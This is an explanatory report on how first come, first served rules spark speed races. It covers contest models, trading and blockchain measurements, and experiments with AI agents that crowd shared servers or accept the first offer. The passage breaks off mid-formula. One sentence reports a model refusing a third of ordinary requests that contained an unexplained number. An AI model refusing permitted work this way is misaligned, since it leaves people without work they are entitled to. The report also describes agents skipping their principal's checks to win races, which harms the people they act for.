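# Mechanisms that reduce speed races among AI agents for shared resources

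## Why does first come, first served turn into a race for speed?

Under a first come, first served rule, whoever runs a system grants requests for something scarce in the order they arrive. Ticket offices, clinics, stock exchanges and many computer systems use this rule. It mostly favours those who turn up early when people make the requests by hand, but with software everyone can ask within a fraction of a second of the thing becoming available, so the order of arrival comes to depend on equipment, connections and code. Automated programs have raced like this for years on stock exchanges and on blockchains, which are transaction records shared by a network of computers. AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that act towards a goal with little human involvement, could end up racing for appointments or computing time.

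Suppose a clinic's booking system releases one cancelled appointment at noon, and four AI agents are watching for it, each acting for a different person, its principal. The clinic is the operator, the party that runs the system and so decides which agent gets the slot. The slot is a contested resource because several agents want it and only one can have it. It is worth 100 to each principal. An agent's latency is the time from when the slot is released to when that agent's request arrives. The prize is winner-take-all because an agent with a latency of 40 milliseconds beats one with 41 and gets the whole slot.

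If none of the four pays for extra speed, each has about a one in four chance, and the slot still goes to somebody who values it at 100. But any principal can improve their odds by paying for speed, say with a server closer to the clinic's or a program that checks the page more often. The others then fall behind unless they pay too. Once all four have paid, the odds are back at one in four, there is still only one appointment, and the money is gone. Economists call the gain from winning a "rent". They use the term "rent dissipation" for the loss of the rent's value through what competitors spend trying to win it.

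*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) traces the race for speed in stock markets to the way exchanges handle messages, which is one at a time, in order of arrival. Several trading firms may see the same news at the same instant, but only the firm whose message arrives first gets the gain. In 2010 a company called Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster microwave links had made it obsolete by the time the paper was written. The paper also measures how long traders had to exploit price gaps between two securities that track the same share index. As firms invested in speed, the median gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, so traders had to be faster to win, but the profit per unit traded stayed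 about the same.

Economists have long studied the slower form of this competition, which is waiting in line. Barzel (1974), in *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting*, analyzed goods that people get by giving up time. Lecture notes from Clemson University (2005) summarize the idea by describing a queue as a way to let people work for a good by standing in line. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, extended Barzel's analysis from waiting to racing, using more than 73,000 homestead claims. Settlers raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier, and Allen and Leonard infer that the resources settlers put into speed reduced what they gained from the land.

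### The contest for one slot

The standard way to work out how much the four agents will spend is a contest model that goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock and that Corchón sets out in general form in *The theory of contests*. Capponi and Zhu (2025) apply it to first come, first served in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*. In their model, N agents compete for a prize worth V. Each agent buys an amount k of speed at a cost of C per unit (the model treats an agent and its principal as one). An agent's chance of winning is its own speed divided by the total speed of all agents.

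Write S for the speed that an agent's rivals buy between them. The agent's average gain is then

V × k / (k + S) − C × k

One more unit of speed raises the first term by V × S / (k + S)². Buying more pays as long as that exceeds C, so the agent stops where

V × S / (k + S)² = C

The agents are all alike, so each buys the same amount, k*. That makes S equal to (N − 1) × k* and k + S equal to N × k*. Substituting these gives

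k* = (N − 1)/N² × V/C

With four agents, a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, each agent spends 18.75, for a total of 75. Each wins a quarter of the time, so it earns 25 on average and keeps 6.25 after paying for speed. Without the race, it would have kept the full 25.

No agent can do better by changing its spending alone. An agent that cut its spending to 10 would win about 15% of the time and keep about 5.1, and one that raised it to 30 would win about 35% of the time and keep about 4.8. An agreement to spend less would not last either. If all four agreed to spend 1 each, an agent that broke the agreement and spent 14.3 would win about 83% of the time and keep about 68. This is why Budish and colleagues describe the speed race as a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would gain from mutual restraint but each has a reason to abandon it.

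Total spending rises with the number of rivals, from 50 for two agents to 90 for ten and 99 for a hundred. The price of speed does not affect total spending. If speed becomes half as expensive, each agent buys twice as much and the total is still 75. Cheaper hardware or faster models would therefore make the race faster without reducing the waste.

Corchón also lets the number of contenders vary. Agents join as long as the average takings, V/N², exceed what they could earn elsewhere. If the alternative is worth 1, ten agents enter the contest for the slot. They spend 90 on speed and forgo earnings of 10, which together equal the entire prize. If the alternative is worth only 0.01, a hundred agents enter. The concern with software is this second case, because an extra copy of a program costs little to run.

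Real contenders are rarely identical, and a race can benefit some while hurting others. Suppose one of the four agents can buy speed at 0.5 a unit while its rivals pay 1. By Corchón's formulas for unequal contenders, it wins about 57% of the time and keeps an average of about 33 after paying for speed, more than the 25 it could have expected with no race. The other three keep about 2 each. If three of the four pay the lower price, the remaining agent does best to spend nothing, and it never gets the slot. A race can therefore leave most participants worse off but still benefit one enough to give it good reason to defend the race.

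Capponi and Zhu give one justification for the formula for the chance of winning. They suppose that each request reaches the operator after a random delay, that an agent can send several copies of the same request, and that the operator acts on whichever copy arrives first. If the delays follow an exponential distribution (one in which a request is equally likely to arrive in the next instant however long it has been on its way), then an agent's chance of being first is exactly its number of copies divided by the total sent by all agents. With another pattern of delays the match need not be exact, so the figures above are better read as a guide to how spending responds than as a forecast for any particular system.

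### How much a small lead is worth

Chance matters much less on some systems. Capponi and Zhu contrast blockchains, where public networks add delays that nobody controls, with stock exchanges, where trading firms place their servers inside the exchange's building and a slight difference in latency decides who goes first. The contest model covers both cases by adding an exponent r. An agent with speed k wins with probability equal to k^r divided by the sum of k^r over all agents.

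At r = 1 this is the contest already described, in which an agent that doubles its speed while its three rivals stand still raises its chance from 25% to 40%. At r = 0.2 the same doubling takes it only to about 28%. At r = 10 the chance is above 99%. Since speed gains an agent more when r is high, agents spend more on it, and the same steps as before give the total:

total spending = r × V × (N − 1)/N

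According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021), the corresponding payoffs hold until r reaches N/(N − 1), which is 4/3 with four agents. At that point, the contenders together spend as much as the prize is worth.

| Exponent r | Each agent spends | All four spend | Each keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 15 | 21.25 |
| 1 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
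| 4/3 | 25 | 100 | 0 |

When r is zero, speed has no effect on who wins. The contest is then a lottery with equal chances, so nobody has a reason to spend anything on speed.

Above the limit, the agents still keep nothing on average, however high r is. As r grows without bound, the fastest agent becomes certain to win, and the contest becomes what economists call an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets anything. No fixed level of spending is stable in such a contest. If three rivals each spend 30, an agent can win by spending 30.01, and each rival then has the same reason to go slightly higher. When spending nears 100, winning gains an agent almost nothing, and an agent that expects to lose would rather spend nothing, which makes a low bid attractive again. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When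 R ≥ 2*, showed that when r is above 2, there is an equilibrium in which contenders choose their spending at random.

When contenders choose their spending at random, their total spending can exceed the prize's value in a single contest, although it cannot on average. For contests that the highest spender is sure to win, *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* puts the frequency of such overspending at 50% with two contenders and 44% as their number grows without limit.

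### Who gets the money

Whether the 75 that the four agents spend is a loss to society depends on where it goes. If the principals pay for a new cable, the work and materials used to lay it only change the order of four requests. If the clinic charges for each request, it receives the 75 and can spend it on nurses. Each principal keeps 6.25 in both cases.

Mamageishvili, Kelkar and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction for blockchains in *Buying Time*. Money spent on cutting latency goes outside the system and does nothing for it, whereas a bid stays inside and can help cover running costs. In practice, a lot of spending is partly waste and partly income for the system. On the networks that Capponi and Zhu study, traders send many copies of one request and pay a fee for every copy that fails. The network collects those fees, so in the four-agent example it would collect the 75, but the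 failed copies also waste capacity that other users need. Similarly, many stock exchanges own or control the buildings where trading firms pay to put their servers, so some of what looks like the cost of a speed race is the exchange's income.

A tax on speed shows the difference. Suppose the tax doubles the price of each unit of speed from 1 to 2. The agents buy half as much speed and still pay 75 in total, but 37.5 of that is now tax revenue and only 37.5 is spent on speed itself. The tax halves the waste but leaves the principals no better off.

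### When the rule is good enough

First come, first served has advantages, and on most systems it probably does no harm. Mamageishvili and colleagues note that it is simple to run, seems fair to most people, and lets the operator deal with each request as it arrives instead of waiting for others. *Transaction Ordering Auctions* (Schlegel, 2023) adds that it gives participants a reason to bring news into the system quickly, which in a market helps keep prices current. The operator also needs to know very little and does not have to take payments or judge who needs the resource most. It does not have to check who is behind each request either, as it would in a lottery where one person might enter many times.

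Agents have little reason to race when their requests rarely collide. The model predicts no spending on speed when only one agent is asking, and a restaurant whose bookings trickle in over a fortnight is close to that case. A speed race needs a moment when several agents learn of the same opening, and a prize large enough to justify spending on speed. An appointment system may have no racing for most of the year but a serious problem on the morning it releases the summer's slots.

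Keeping requests secret does not help much once those conditions hold. Mamageishvili and colleagues point out that the race continues even if every request is encrypted, because a public event, such as a price change, sets it off.

### What an operator can change

Schlegel treats every ordering rule as a contest, so choosing a rule means choosing what participants compete on, such as latency, money, or the number of requests they send. Sorting the remedies this way is useful because it draws attention to where participants will spend next.

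An operator can keep ranking requests by arrival time but add a random delay to each one, so that a small lead often disappears. In the model, this corresponds to lowering r, and a fall from 1 to 0.2 would cut the four agents' spending from 75 to 15. Deng and colleagues note that a contest's designer can always choose to observe effort less precisely than the technology allows.

Alternatively, the operator can treat near-simultaneous arrivals as ties by batching, which means collecting requests over an interval and ignoring the order in which they arrived. A one-millisecond lead then matters only when a request arrives close to the cut-off. Ties still have to be broken, so batching always includes a second rule for picking the winner.

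That second rule, or a rule used without any batching, can use a sealed bid that rivals cannot see before bidding closes, a measure of need, or a random draw instead of speed. Agents then compete on whatever decides the outcome. With bids, the agents' spending goes to the seller. With a draw, spending should fall to zero if each principal gets only one entry. If principals can buy as many entries as they like at a price of 1, an agent's chance of winning is its share of all entries. This is the same formula as in the original race, so the four agents again spend 75.

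## How much do speed races cost where they have been measured?

Most systems record who got a contested resource but not who tried and failed, which makes speed races hard to measure. A stock exchange's public data list every trade and every price posted or withdrawn, so a request that arrives too late to change any of these does not appear. Researchers have found records of failed attempts in two places, the London Stock Exchange's record of the messages it sends to firms whose requests fail and blockchains, which publish failed transactions alongside successful ones.

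### Sniping

On a stock exchange, firms race to act on prices that have just gone out of date. Some trading firms post prices at which they will buy or sell a share, and they earn the gap between the two from investors who trade with them. Suppose a share is worth £10.00, and a firm offers to buy it at £9.98 and sell it at £10.02. If public news then raises the share's value to £10.08, anyone who buys at £10.02 gains 6p at the firm's expense. The firm races to cancel its offer while its rivals race to buy. Traders call it sniping when a rival takes the outdated price before the firm can cancel it.

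The owner of an offer usually loses the race to cancel it, even if all the firms are equally fast, because the exchange handles messages one at a time (Budish 2023, *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*). If five firms race, four are trying to buy and only one is trying to cancel, so the exchange handles a rival's order first four times out of five.

Firms that post prices expect to lose money this way, so they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover it. In Budish's model, what investors pay through the gap has to equal the total value of the sniping prizes:

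investor trades × half the gap = jumps in value × gain from sniping each one

The prices above fit this condition if the value always jumps by 8p, up or down, and three investors each trade one share for every jump. Each investor pays 2p, half the gap, so the three pay 6p in total. The firm that posted the price collects that 6p and loses 6p to a sniper four times out of five, so it keeps 1.2p on average. Each of the other four firms wins 6p one time in five, which also averages 1.2p. Together the five firms make 6p, all of it from investors. If more firms join until the profit only just covers the cost of being fast, the firms spend the whole 6p on speed.

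### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured speed races using about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The messages covered shares in the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, which provided the data after a formal request from the UK's financial regulator. A single clock just outside the exchange's firewall timestamped each message to the nearest microsecond (a millionth of a second). After that point, the firm that sent the message can do nothing more to speed it up.

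Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race if at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price and at the same time, with at least one trying to take that price, at least one succeeding and at least one failing. Because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant, they treated two messages as simultaneous if the second came too soon to be a reaction to the first. The cutoff was the time the exchange took to process the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, plus the 29 microseconds that the fastest firms needed to respond to the result, up to a maximum of 500 microseconds.

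By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages were timed at random, two would arrive that close together only about one to four times a day, so coincidence explains very few of the races.

The most common gap between the first winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, a losing message reached the exchange before the winning one, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order. In the rest, the first message to arrive won, so the exchange is close to the extreme form of the contest model, where the fastest agent is certain to win. Races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day for the average FTSE 100 share, but 22% of the value traded in FTSE 100 shares changed hands during them.

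Six firms won 82% of the races. The same six also accounted for more than 80% of the losses, because they entered so many races. A sniper won about 90% of races, and the firm that had posted the price cancelled it first in only about 10%. The six firms did about 80% of the successful sniping, measured by the amount traded, but had posted only 42% of what the snipers took. Much of the money therefore went from slower firms to faster ones. The slower firms rarely tried to cancel in time, perhaps because they had already lost by the time they noticed the news.

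### What the races cost other traders

The average race was worth about £2, or roughly half the smallest step by which the price could move, but there were about 71,000 races a day across the 350 companies. Sniping carried some risk, since the winner had lost money one second later in about a fifth of races. Aquilina and colleagues put the profits at £42 for every £1 million traded on the exchange, or £53 for every £1 million traded outside races. They estimate that ending sniping would make it 17% cheaper for investors to trade immediately.

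Speed races in share trading cost an estimated £60 million or so a year across the UK. Applying the London rate to the value of shares traded worldwide in 2018 gives about $5 billion.

These estimates depend a lot on how close together two messages must be to count as simultaneous. With a window of 50 microseconds, races make up about 10% of trading and ending sniping would save investors 7%. With a window of 3 milliseconds, which includes somewhat slower firms, races make up 44% of trading and the saving is 42%. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015, and it leaves out futures, currencies and government bonds, where firms race too. The evidence that races are frequent is much firmer than any single estimate of their cost.

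### Repeated attempts on blockchains

Second-layer blockchains such as Arbitrum, Base and Optimism process transactions away from the main Ethereum blockchain and post the results to it in batches, which keeps fees low. Some of the programs that run on these blockchains are exchanges. When a token's price differs between two of these exchanges, the first trader to buy it at the lower price and sell it at the higher one makes a profit.

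In *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025) identified automated programs that trade on price gaps and studied their activity from August 2023 to May 2025. Many of the programs send a transaction without first checking whether it would make a profit. The transaction checks prices when it runs and trades if it finds a gap. Otherwise it stops, but it has still used computing capacity and the program has still paid a fee. One program on Optimism sent the same instruction nearly 8 million times and traded about 8,000 times, or roughly once per thousand attempts.

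In the first quarter of 2025, these programs used more than half of all computation on Base and Optimism through their repeated attempts. They paid only 23% of the fees on Base and 17% on Optimism, because they paid less per unit of computation than other users did.

| Network | Main ordering rule | Share of computation used | Attempts that led to a trade | Typical price per unit of computation (Arbitrum = 100) |
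|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Highest fee first | 51% | 6.3% | 61 |
| Optimism | Highest fee first | 55% | 12% | 5 |
| Arbitrum | First come, first served | 7% | 52.6% | 100 |

Use was heaviest where transactions are ranked by fee. Base and Optimism rank them this way and, as Capponi and Zhu explain, use arrival time to break ties. Arbitrum ranked them purely by arrival until April 2025, when it began auctioning a head start. Solmaz and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Where fees set the order, a program can offer a low fee to land just behind the trades that create price gaps, whereas on Arbitrum it has to time its arrival. Arbitrum also has a minimum fee, which makes speculative attempts more expensive, and it produces a block of transactions about every quarter of a second instead of every two seconds. Because the networks differ in all these ways, the comparison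 cannot isolate the effect of the ordering rule.

Much of the activity on Base and Optimism is also closer to searching than to racing, since a program that checks for a price gap and finds none may not have lost a race. Arbitrum provides better evidence of lost races. Its third and fourth largest programs rarely sent the same instruction twice, which suggests that they calculated each trade in advance for a particular opportunity. Even so, 39% of one program's transactions and 55% of the other's failed. Some of those failures were probably lost races, although prices can also move for other reasons.

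When Base and Optimism gained capacity, the trading programs took up most of it. An upgrade to Ethereum in March 2024 made second-layer transactions much cheaper, and Base then raised its target for computation roughly tenfold. On Optimism, other activity showed no consistent rise. Similarly, agents in the contest model buy twice as much speed when its price halves. An operator that buys more servers to handle a surge in automated requests may receive even more requests.

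### Why traders send copies

Capponi and Zhu, who cite measurements by Gogol and colleagues and by Solmaz and colleagues, attribute the duplicate transactions to random delays on public networks. A faster connection gives traders an earlier place in the queue on a stock exchange, but it may not on these networks, so traders send the same transaction several times instead.

Sending a second copy of a request can improve an agent's chance of winning more than a slightly faster line does. In a contest among four agents, assume each request has a random delay averaging 100 milliseconds, exponentially distributed as in the contest model. Buying a line that is 3 milliseconds faster raises one agent's chance of winning from 25% to about 27%. Sending a second copy instead raises it to 40%, because the second copy has its own delay and may get through quickly when the first does not. The New York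 to Chicago cable also saved 3 milliseconds, at enormous expense, while a second copy on a blockchain costs one more small fee.

Firms do not always respond to random delays by sending duplicate messages. The London exchange's computers also added small random delays, so a firm could in principle have improved its chances by sending the same message through several entry points. Aquilina and colleagues found no evidence that firms did this, and their best guess is that the exchange would easily have noticed. An operator that knows who is behind each request may be able to prevent duplicates even if it cannot stop firms from buying faster lines.

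### Costs that do not show up

The London figures measure the prize, not what firms spent trying to win it. Capponi and Zhu point out that firms keep their spending on connections and equipment private. A few costs are public, such as the price of the New York to Chicago cable. Budish estimates that US stock exchanges collect more than $1 billion a year in fees for speed technology, though not all of that is waste.

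If new firms could enter freely, competition would push spending on speed up to the full value of the prize. But six firms win most of the races, so the fastest may keep a good part of that value as profit. The $5 billion is therefore an estimate of the yearly prize, and nobody outside the firms knows how much of it they spend on speed.

The London method also misses races in which the slower firms never send a message. A firm that sees the news late may notice that the stale price is already gone and do nothing. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which would make their count too low.

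Speed races can also harm people who don't take part in them. In London, these people face wider gaps between buying and selling prices, which the 17% estimate is meant to capture. On blockchains, they lose capacity. Trading programs used half of one network's computation, but the harm to other users depends on how much more they paid in fees and how many transactions they gave up on. Agents could similarly harm patients who book clinic appointments by hand if they checked the booking site so often that it became slow.

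## Do AI agents race for shared resources?

The races in London and on blockchains were between conventional trading programs, which follow instructions written in advance. An AI agent runs a model to decide what to do, so it can handle a wider range of tasks but takes longer on each one. Experiments show that AI agents can gain from answering sooner, and that agents acting for customers often accept the first offer they receive. Even when speed doesn't matter, agents crowd one resource and leave another idle.

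These problems are easy to confuse because each can leave an agent without what it asked for. A clinic that books first come, first served rewards speed, and it could stop doing so by changing its rule. If a patient's agent asks several clinics for an appointment and accepts the first reply, the fastest clinic gets the patient even though none of the clinics has a rule about speed. If every patient's agent asks for Monday morning while Tuesday stays empty, slots go to waste however quickly the requests arrive.

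All the experiments on racing, early offers and crowding described here used simulations or games. They show what agents do under set conditions but cannot show how often AI agents race for real bookings, tickets or trades.

### AI agents and scripted programs

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the fastest language model tested took 142 milliseconds to choose a move in a computer game, nearly 5,000 times as long as the fastest London firms needed to respond to a message. An agent that had to run such a model before every order would lose all of the London races. It could still take part by writing a conventional program to place the orders. The race would then be between scripts again, although AI agents might make it cheaper to enter.

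Conventional programs can also make better decisions than language models on narrow tasks. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested language models against three conventional programs in negotiations between shippers and carriers. The language models clearly lost 42 of 54 comparisons and clearly won 4, all against the weakest of the hand-designed programs. The models included Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

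AI agents are therefore more likely to race each other where a request takes some judgement, such as reading a clinic's messages or weighing up several offers. Agents there take tenths of a second or more to respond, and can save time by using a smaller model or doing less checking.

### Giving up quality for speed

Kang and colleagues built two tests in which slow answers put an agent at a disadvantage. One, HFTBench, is a simulated stock exchange that replays second-by-second prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024. Each agent starts with $10,000, and all see the same information at the same moment. When the gap between the buying and selling prices exceeds 2%, the agents start deciding whether to trade. The exchange ranks them by response time and gives faster agents better prices, an advantage that shrinks steadily as response time grows. An agent can still profit from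 coming second, so being slow is less of a disadvantage in HFTBench than in a winner-take-all race.

The other test uses the fighting game *Street Fighter*, where the characters keep moving while the agents decide what to do. Kang and colleagues ran 40 matches between each pair of models and rated each model on the results.

The agents in both tests ran on versions of one language model, Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger versions generally make better decisions but take longer. Kang and colleagues also sped up each version by compressing it, which means storing the numbers in its calculations less precisely, with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16. Their own method keeps most of a model's layers at 8 bits and reduces the layers that lower precision harms least to 4.

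| Test | Parameters | Average bits | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFTBench | 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | Gained 26.5% in the day |
| HFTBench | 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | Gained 23.1% |
| HFTBench | 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | Gained 17.2% |
| HFTBench | 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | Lost 3.3% |
| HFTBench | 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | Lost 12.9% |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 6.8 | 195 ms | Rating 5.99 |
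| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 7.2 | 354 ms | Rating 2.33 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 16 | 349 ms | Rating 0.25 |
| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion | 8 | 142 ms | Rating −1.25 |

The best performer in HFTBench was the largest model with light compression, which nearly halved its response time. Compressed further, with 40% of its layers at 4 bits, the model answered in 623 milliseconds but gained only 12.9%. With 60% at 4 bits, it stopped producing usable answers. The 7-billion-parameter model was faster than the best performer but lost money because it made bad trades.

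A smaller model won at *Street Fighter* because it answered sooner. The larger model was better when both took about the same time. At roughly 350 milliseconds, the 7-billion-parameter model had a rating of 2.33 and the 3-billion-parameter model had 0.25. The smallest model was even faster but played badly. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so an agent gains nothing by answering in less than 200 milliseconds.

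The evidence for the best settings is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The paper's summary presents 80% and 26.52% as improvements, but they are the best versions' win rate and daily gain. The 3-billion-parameter model won 80% of 40 matches against its own uncompressed version at its best setting, compared with 72.5% under plain 8-bit compression. That difference is only three wins and could easily be chance. HFTBench also covers just two stocks on one day, and Kang and colleagues report only the compression setting that worked best for each model. Moderate compression helped both models and heavy compression ruined both, so this broader pattern is more convincing.

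In the contest model, agents spend money to be faster, but here they give up some decision quality. The version that won at *Street Fighter* was noticeably worse at predicting text than the 8-bit version it beat, which hardly matters in a fighting game but could matter a lot elsewhere. Suppose an agent needs two seconds to check its principal's calendar before booking a clinic appointment. If its rivals skip the check, it has to skip it too or lose the slot. Once they all skip it, none has gained an advantage, but more of the slots go to people who can't attend, a loss that wouldn't appear in any technology budget.

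Newer models face the same trade-off. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a shooting game that keeps running while they decide what to do. When agents competed, as in a version where four fight to be the last survivor, the delay hurt the stronger models, which could narrow their lead over the weaker ones. The delay hurt all five models when four agents had to collect coins together. Putting a single controller in charge of the team improved coordination, but the extra time it took could cancel out the benefit.

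Tests of trading agents often leave out speed. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies, published up to September 2026, that tested language-model agents' trades in simulated markets, in live markets or on past prices. Only 47 reported how the market executed the agents' orders. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a slow agent would have got the price the study credited to it.

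### Taking the first offer

Speed can also decide who wins when no rule ranks requests by arrival. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some AI agents act for customers and others for businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. It is instructed to find a business that meets all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price. The contested resource is the customer's order, which the customer's agent gives to the business it chooses.

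Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of speed by comparing how often agents chose the first, second and third offers to reach them. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. Every model chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions.

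Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but one of their results falls below that range. When GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. The percentages are a better guide than the ratios, which become unstable when agents almost never choose the third offer.

In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues changed only the order of three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose all three about equally often, so the agents did not simply prefer whatever came first. An agent receives search results together, but offers arrive one at a time, so it can pay for the first acceptable offer before it has seen the others.

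This habit gives businesses a reason to race. If a contractor makes £100 on each job, replying first instead of third to a GPT-4.1 agent earns it about £47 more per request on average. With an agent that always accepts the first offer, the gain is the full £100. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could invest in faster replies instead of better offers. Their simulation did not test this prediction, because the businesses in it could not invest in speed and none of the agents learned from earlier rounds.

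The test also doesn't fully support the claim that speed beats quality. Bansal and colleagues mention no difference in quality between early and late offers when they describe it. If the three offers were equally good, a customer lost nothing by taking the first. To measure the harm, a test would need later offers that were better by a known amount.

There is some indirect evidence of harm. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit (the value of the orders that met their needs minus what they paid) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. This may be partly because agents accepted early offers, since a longer list makes it more likely that an unsuitable business replies first. But some agents may also have been worse at picking which businesses to contact from a long list.

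A marketplace could remove the advantage of replying first by batching the offers, but their order in the list could still affect what some models choose. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 choices between hotels and presented each choice in two orders. Five models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever its price or quality. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, considered what the hotels offered, although one still chose the earlier-listed hotel about 81% of the time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports a strong bias towards earlier options in language-model shopping agents. A marketplace that batches offers would therefore also need to shuffle them.

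Kireyev tested the order of hotels on a list, so his results do not show whether newer models still accept the first offer to arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* measured the bias in models available in 2025, and current models may be more or less biased.

### Crowding without a race

AI agents already share computing capacity, and they can slow each other down without trying to beat each other. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes severe slowdowns when many agents run on the same servers, with some agents slowing down much more than others. An agent's task can take many calls to a model, so the delays add up. Lee and colleagues propose judging fairness by how much longer each agent takes than it would if it had the servers to itself.

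Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied crowding in a repeated game with seven agents and a resource with room for one to six of them. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back, without knowing how many it could hold or what the others would do. If too many tried, the resource overloaded and those that held back scored a point; otherwise, those that used it scored. The agents ran on very small language models, such as GPT-2, which predicted the next round's demand from recent figures. Separate code turned each prediction into a probability of trying to use the resource.

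By "intelligence", Johnson means using different models, letting agents adjust to their results and letting them form groups. He compares populations with these features to agents that choose at random, each trying to use the resource with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With room for one agent, random choice overloads the resource in about 26% of rounds, while the population with all three features overloaded it in 91.5%. Some agents still scored well, mostly by staying away, which earns a point whenever the resource overloads.

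The result reversed when capacity was higher. With five places for seven agents, choosing at random overloads the resource in about 36% of rounds, while the varied agents that adjusted to their results almost never overloaded it. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to agents determines whether the added features help.

The comparison favours random choice in one respect, because someone who knew the capacity and the number of agents set the right probability in advance. The models also did nothing but predict a number, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that can reason about each other. Johnson cites work by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in the same game.

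Johnson's agents all chose at once, so none could arrive early. The overloads happened because too many of them made the same choice in the same round, so changing how the resource treats early arrivals would not have helped.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found a similar problem with current models. Their agents each had one job to run on one of two simulated servers, A or B. Server A had recovered from a failure and could process six jobs per round, while server B could process two. In the main test, nine agents still had jobs to run and only one round was left. Each agent received a record showing that a request to A had just succeeded, and none could see what the others were choosing. If m agents chose A and b chose B, then

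jobs completed = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Sending seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs, the most possible. If all nine agents chose A, only six jobs would finish and B would go unused.

Ezaki and colleagues ran the test 24 times with each of five models. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88. Agents that each chose A with a probability of 74% would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

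The operator in this experiment already batched requests and drew lots when a server received too many. Both are remedies for speed races, but four of the five models still left about a quarter of the capacity unused. A rule that favoured speed would only have changed which six of the nine jobs ran on server A.

The incentives also differ from those in a speed race, where an agent has to keep up with its rivals. Here, an agent could have gained by choosing differently from the others. If eight others chose A, a ninth request to A had a two in three chance of success, while a request to B was certain to succeed. The agents did not know that nine of them were left, but telling Luna and Haiku the number did not solve the problem, and Haiku still chose A every time.

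Information about other agents' requests could even make crowding worse. In another test, both servers worked throughout and 16 Luna agents each had a job. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A. The ten whose requests failed all switched to B, and the eight still waiting then went back to A. After three rounds they had completed 14 jobs, although the servers could have handled all 16 in two. Jobs finished sooner when the agents could not see the request counts.

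Giving the agents different information helped. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's instructions without explaining what it was for. In one version, all nine agents received the same number, and in another, each received a different one.

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
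| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

*Average jobs completed, out of a possible eight.*

Sol tended to choose B only when its number was high. When all nine agents had the same number, a high one could move most of the group to B, which completed even fewer jobs. Giving the agents different numbers split them between the two servers. Haiku ignored the numbers, and in a separate test Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. A method that spreads out one model's requests may therefore not work on another's. Ezaki and colleagues also saw the same model respond differently to identical instructions on different dates.

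Crowding on A costs nothing if the server has enough room or time for every job. For n jobs, h remaining rounds, and servers with capacities a and b, the loss when every agent keeps choosing A is

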